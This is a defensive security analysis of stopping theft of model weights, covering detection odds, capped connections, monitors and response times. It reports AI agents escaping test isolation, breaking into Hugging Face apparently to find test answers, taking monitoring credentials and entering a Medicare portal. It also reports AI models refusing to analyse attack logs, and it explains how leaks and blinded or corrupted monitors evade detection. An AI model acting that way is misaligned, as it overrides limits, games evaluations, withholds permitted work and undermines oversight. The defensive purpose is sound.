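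Random variation in traffic gives some reason to expect the risk to fall that steeply on a busy service. Suppose the illustrative public service's daily total of 4 terabytes normally varies at random by about 5%, or 200 gigabytes. Over five days, those variations typically add up to only about 450 gigabytes, because busy days partly cancel out quiet ones, so a thief who adds 2 terabytes in that time stands out clearly. Over 100 days, they typically add up to 2 terabytes, as much as the stolen file, and the theft is hard to distinguish from a slightly busy season. Keeping records for longer doesn't solve this, because the random variation grows along with the amount the thief has sent.

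On the illustrative internal system, the same 100-day theft would use 20 of the 24 gigabytes the system sends each day, so the daily chance of detection could stay high for the whole transfer.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* says the thief must either get caught or send data at an undetectable rate. At that rate, p is zero and the formula gives the thief a 100% chance of finishing the transfer, however long it takes. The defender can then only hope that the model goes out of date before the transfer finishes.

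### When the intruder has blinded the monitors

The formula also assumes that the monitors work. Let b be the chance that the intruder has disabled or deceived them before the transfer starts. Then:

chance that the thief finishes = b + (1 − b)(1 − p)^(T − R)

If there is a 20% chance that the monitors are blinded (b), working monitors have a 10% chance per day of detecting the theft (p), and the response takes two days, the thief has a 34% chance of success with an 18.5-day transfer and a 20% chance with a 185-day one. Making the transfer ten times longer therefore lowers the thief's chance by only 14 percentage points, and slowing it further cannot bring that chance below 20%. When p is 1%, the same slowdown lowers it from 88% to 33%. The risk of blinded monitors therefore matters most to a developer whose detection is otherwise good.

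That developer would do better to protect the monitors. Lowering b from 20% to 5% cuts the odds for the 18.5-day transfer from 34% to 22%, nearly as much as making the transfer ten times longer. A second monitor that the intruder has to blind separately could lower b from 20% to 4%, unless the same administrator account controls both.

The value of b probably isn't constant either. It should rise with T, because a 185-day transfer gives an intruder six months to tamper with the monitors. Monitors can also fail without an intruder's help, as Equifax's did when a certificate expired, and this affects the odds in the same way.

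### How quickly a monitor can notice

Inference verification, which checks the model's answers against their seeds, has the best measured detection speeds. The October 2026 tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues show how many answers it needs to raise a trustworthy alarm.

Rounding noise makes honest servers fail this check too. On the four open models the team tested, 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one token that didn't match. Honest servers mismatched roughly 10% to 40% of the time in the closest ties between two tokens, but less than 0.1% of the time when one token was the clear winner. A mismatch on a clear winner is much stronger evidence of tampering.

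The team's monitor adds up this evidence like a gambler betting that the server is dishonest. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that wasn't a close tie, and 0 otherwise. The rate q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, measured beforehand on trusted traffic. The stake, λ, depends only on earlier answers. If q is 5%, the largest stake allowed is 10. At that stake, an answer with A = 1 multiplies the score by 10.5, and an answer with A = 0 halves it.

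The monitor keeps seven such scores, each with a different definition of a close tie, and raises the alarm when their average reaches 200. On honest traffic the scores aren't expected to grow, so the chance that their average ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another half a percent for a bad estimate of q brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%. A service that runs all year needs a limit that covers the whole run, because a test with a 1% false-alarm rate each time would raise about 14 false alarms a day if a developer repeated it every minute.

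The monitor typically needed 6 to 14 answers to catch an intruder who couldn't see the seeds, and collecting that many may take hours. If a compromised server sends one answer a second and the trusted server checks one in a thousand, 14 checked answers take about four hours. This estimate assumes that every answer carries hidden data. A thief who hid data in only some answers would go undetected longer but also send less.

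When the intruder knew the seeds, the monitor's success varied with the model and the leak rate. On Qwen3-32B, it caught every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers, but only 6% of those that leaked 0.010. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. That model's honest mismatches were more common and less confined to close ties, which made leaks easier to hide.

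At 0.030 bits per token, the 2-terabyte model compressed 16-fold would take about 33 days to leave the trillion-token service. The team expects that a more detailed score could catch slower leaks, but nobody has yet shown this.

The monitor also needs a baseline of normal traffic, measured while the server is known to be clean. If an intruder is already leaking data during the measurement, the leak becomes part of the baseline. The developer has to repeat the measurement whenever the model, the software or the mix of customers' questions changes, so an intruder who stays for a year may get several chances to corrupt the baseline.

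### How quickly organisations respond

If a monitor detected an 18.5-day transfer within a few hours, people would still have most of the 18.5 days to act. Ordinary companies often take longer than 18.5 days to detect and contain a breach. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives figures from IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, for 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. On average, they took 183 days to identify it and another 64 to contain it. A few very long cases can raise averages like these.

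If the response takes 64 days, the thief always completes an 18.5-day transfer. Assuming that an average of 183 days to notice a breach means about a 0.55% chance of noticing it each day, the thief also completes about half of 185-day transfers. A developer that watches its outbound traffic should do much better, because most of the organisations behind these figures weren't losing terabytes through a narrow connection, and containing a breach can involve much more than cutting one link.

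OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026 show in more detail how an AI developer responds to an intrusion. The intruders were OpenAI's own AI agents, and none of the incidents was a theft of weights. In the best-documented case, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from systems meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test's answers.

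According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had seen signs of trouble well before this. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents carried on until they overloaded an internal software service on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

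The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began shutting down the tests at 17:37. On 20 July, 12 to 36 hours after the alert, they blocked outbound traffic from the research systems involved. OpenAI told Hugging Face that same day and the public the next day. It was still finding and shutting down a version of the models on 29 July.

OpenAI took longer to notice another incident. One of its agents got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review older activity, and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion.

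The table shows how much of a 2-terabyte model a thief could have sent through a 10-megabit connection in the same lengths of time.

| Interval | Length | Share of the model sent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on 27 June to taking the software service offline | 8 days | 43% |
| Agents' return to the internet on 8 July to the alert on 19 July | 11.5 days | 62% |
| Alert on 19 July to the first shutdowns | 5.6 hours | 1.3% |
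| Entry to the Medicare portal to its discovery | About 8 weeks | All of it |

Once staff took an alert seriously, they acted fast enough to stop any transfer that had more than a day or two left to run. Most of the delay came earlier, before anyone noticed the activity or while staff thought it was harmless. A theft of weights might well set off clearer alarms, since the research systems in these incidents had lighter safeguards than OpenAI's public products. But even the fast response on 19 July would have been too slow to stop the 4.4-hour transfer. If that transfer had started when the alert came, it would have finished over an hour before the first shutdown.

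Defenders could also lose their monitoring during a response. Less than three hours after the alert that same afternoon, and before staff had started shutting down the tests, the agents had obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the credentials to interfere with the tool.

### Faster intruders, same transfer

Intruders are getting faster at the steps before data theft. The average time criminal hackers take to spread from the first machine they enter to others fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). In one intrusion, data started leaving within four minutes of the break-in (Salivio, 2026). Some criminal groups break in and then pass their access to another group. The median time before the second group takes over fell from more than eight hours in 2022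 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher.

AI agents can also do the harder parts of an intrusion quickly. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code in one small part of the system to full control of several server clusters in under 13 hours.

None of this speeds up a capped transfer. Two terabytes take 18.5 days to pass through a full 10-megabit connection whether the intruder reached the weights in half an hour or half a year. As intruders reach the weights faster, defenders have less time to catch them on the way in, and the transfer makes up more of the time that remains. This is a good argument for caps even against skilled attackers, though AI might weaken it by helping a thief compress the weights further, hide more data in each answer or find a connection that the developer forgot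 to cap.

Defenders can use AI as well. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that half of the breached organisations had AI agents helping with threat hunting, response and containment. But a model may refuse to process the evidence. Two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. A developer would want to discover such a refusal before a theft begins, since a short transfer could be mostly complete after a delay of a few hours.

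### Automatic cut-offs and false alarms

For transfers that take hours, the developer has to let software cut the connection without human approval. Anthropic announced that its systems can block suspicious traffic, but it didn't say how fast they do so or whether a person has to approve the block.

The main objection is that software will sometimes cut off paying customers by mistake. Suppose the software checks each connection once a minute and wrongly cuts it off once in a million checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so each connection would be wrongly cut off about once every two years. A developer with 50 connections would have about 26 false cut-offs a year.

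The direct cost of false cut-offs may be small. A service that earns $10 billion a year takes in about $1.1 million an hour. If each false cut-off takes down one of the 50 connections for an hour, the lost revenue is about $23,000 each time, or $600,000 a year at 26 false cut-offs a year. That is less than 1% of the reported $78 million computing cost of training GPT-4. Cutting off the whole service 26 times a year would lose about $30 million in revenue and probably many customers. An automatic cut-off is therefore much easier to justify for one data centre or one group of servers than for the whole service.

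But false alarms rarely occur at random. When one data centre fails, its customers move to the others, whose outbound traffic suddenly rises. A cut-off triggered by this rise could take down a second data centre and push still more traffic onto the rest. An attacker could also set off false alarms on purpose until tired engineers loosened the rule. If real attempts came once in ten years, 26 false alarms a year would mean 260 for every real attempt, and staff would learn to expect alarms to be false. The advice on 27 June to let the test continue shows how easily people can accept an innocent explanation for a real alert.

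A gentler option is to slow the connection first and investigate afterwards. Suppose software detects a 4.4-hour transfer after half an hour and cuts the connection's speed to a tenth. The remaining 3.9 hours of copying would take 39 hours, long enough for people to meet, check the logs and decide what to do. Customers would have to wait or move to other data centres, but a false alarm would not cause a complete outage at the affected one.

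Developers can also run an alert through several automatic checks before a person sees it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for monitoring the company's own AI agents. It starts with simple probes of a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, automated investigation, and finally human responders. The same arrangement could reduce false alarms about outbound data, provided the extra checks don't take up too much of the time available during a short transfer.

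### Who can stop a paying service

Once an alarm looks real, someone must be willing to stop a service that may earn more than a million dollars an hour. If only a senior executive may do that, R includes the time it takes to wake the executive, explain the evidence and persuade them to act without waiting for more. An engineer who can cut the connection without approval is much faster, but may hesitate unless the company promises not to punish an honest mistake.

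After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed the default for its research systems. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and its most severe alerts page responders at any hour. Responders may end an experiment, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the page, and it plans to specify who can decide to isolate or restore systems.

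These rules would keep R to about an hour in most cases, which is fast enough for a 12-hour transfer if detection is good. However, they apply to research, where a mistaken pause delays an experiment but doesn't disconnect customers. An intruder who controls the server can also keep sending files after the model has stopped answering, so responders need authority over the network connection as well as the model.

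Governments may require developers to have some of these powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only a short list of events, which doesn't include weight theft as such. A government order would probably come too late to stop a transfer that takes hours, but the developer's own staff could also use the switch once it was in place.

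Commercial models can survive a long interruption. Tom's Hardware reports that US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026, almost as long as the 18.5-day transfer. Taking a model offline for a few hours to investigate a suspected theft seems modest by comparison.

If a cloud partner runs the servers, the developer may also need someone at that partner to act. The Medicare case shows how slowly a warning can travel between organisations. OpenAI emailed a public inbox that Australian officials checked once a day. They read the message the next day, informed the country's cyber intelligence agency four days later, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also found delays on the government's side. A named contact with a phone number, and a prior agreement on who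 may cut which connection, would remove most of that delay.

### Drills

A developer can measure R by simulating a theft. It could send a harmless file of random data, as large as the model, through the capped connection without warning the people on duty, and time each step until somebody cuts it off. It would also learn whether the person with authority can be reached by phone. Drills would be most informative at inconvenient times, such as a holiday weekend or a product launch, or with one of the monitors switched off.

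Drills measure p less well. Suppose a developer runs 20 one-day drills and its monitors catch two. The best estimate of p is 10%, but the true value could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. For an 18.5-day transfer with a two-day response, the thief's chance of success is therefore between 0.2% and about 80%. The developer would need hundreds of drills for a useful estimate, which is feasible only if software runs most of them. OpenAI plans automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. Even then, a drill measures only the chance of catching a thief who acts as the drill's designers would.

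### What each transfer time demands

The table assumes that the developer wants to stop nine thefts in ten. For each transfer time, it gives a workable response time and the chance of detection that the formula requires at that response time. If there is more than a 10% chance that the intruder has stopped the monitors from working, the developer misses the target in every row.

| Transfer time | Response within | Detection needed | What could respond in time |
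|---|---|---|---|
| 160 seconds | 10 seconds | 60% a minute | Software alone |
| 4.4 hours | 10 minutes | 42% an hour | Software that cuts or slows the connection before anyone investigates |
| 12 hours | 1 hour | 19% an hour | An engineer on duty who can cut the connection without permission |
| 5 days | 12 hours | 40% a day | Managers who can decide overnight |
| 18.5 days | 2 days | 13% a day | A team about as fast as OpenAI's after the alert of 19 July |
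| 100 days | 1 week | 2.4% a day | A weekly security review that can order a shutdown |
| 185 days | 2 weeks | 1.3% a day | A slower investigation, if the monitors stay reliable for six months |
| 2 years | 64 days | 0.35% a day | An organisation no faster than the average in IBM's breach figures |
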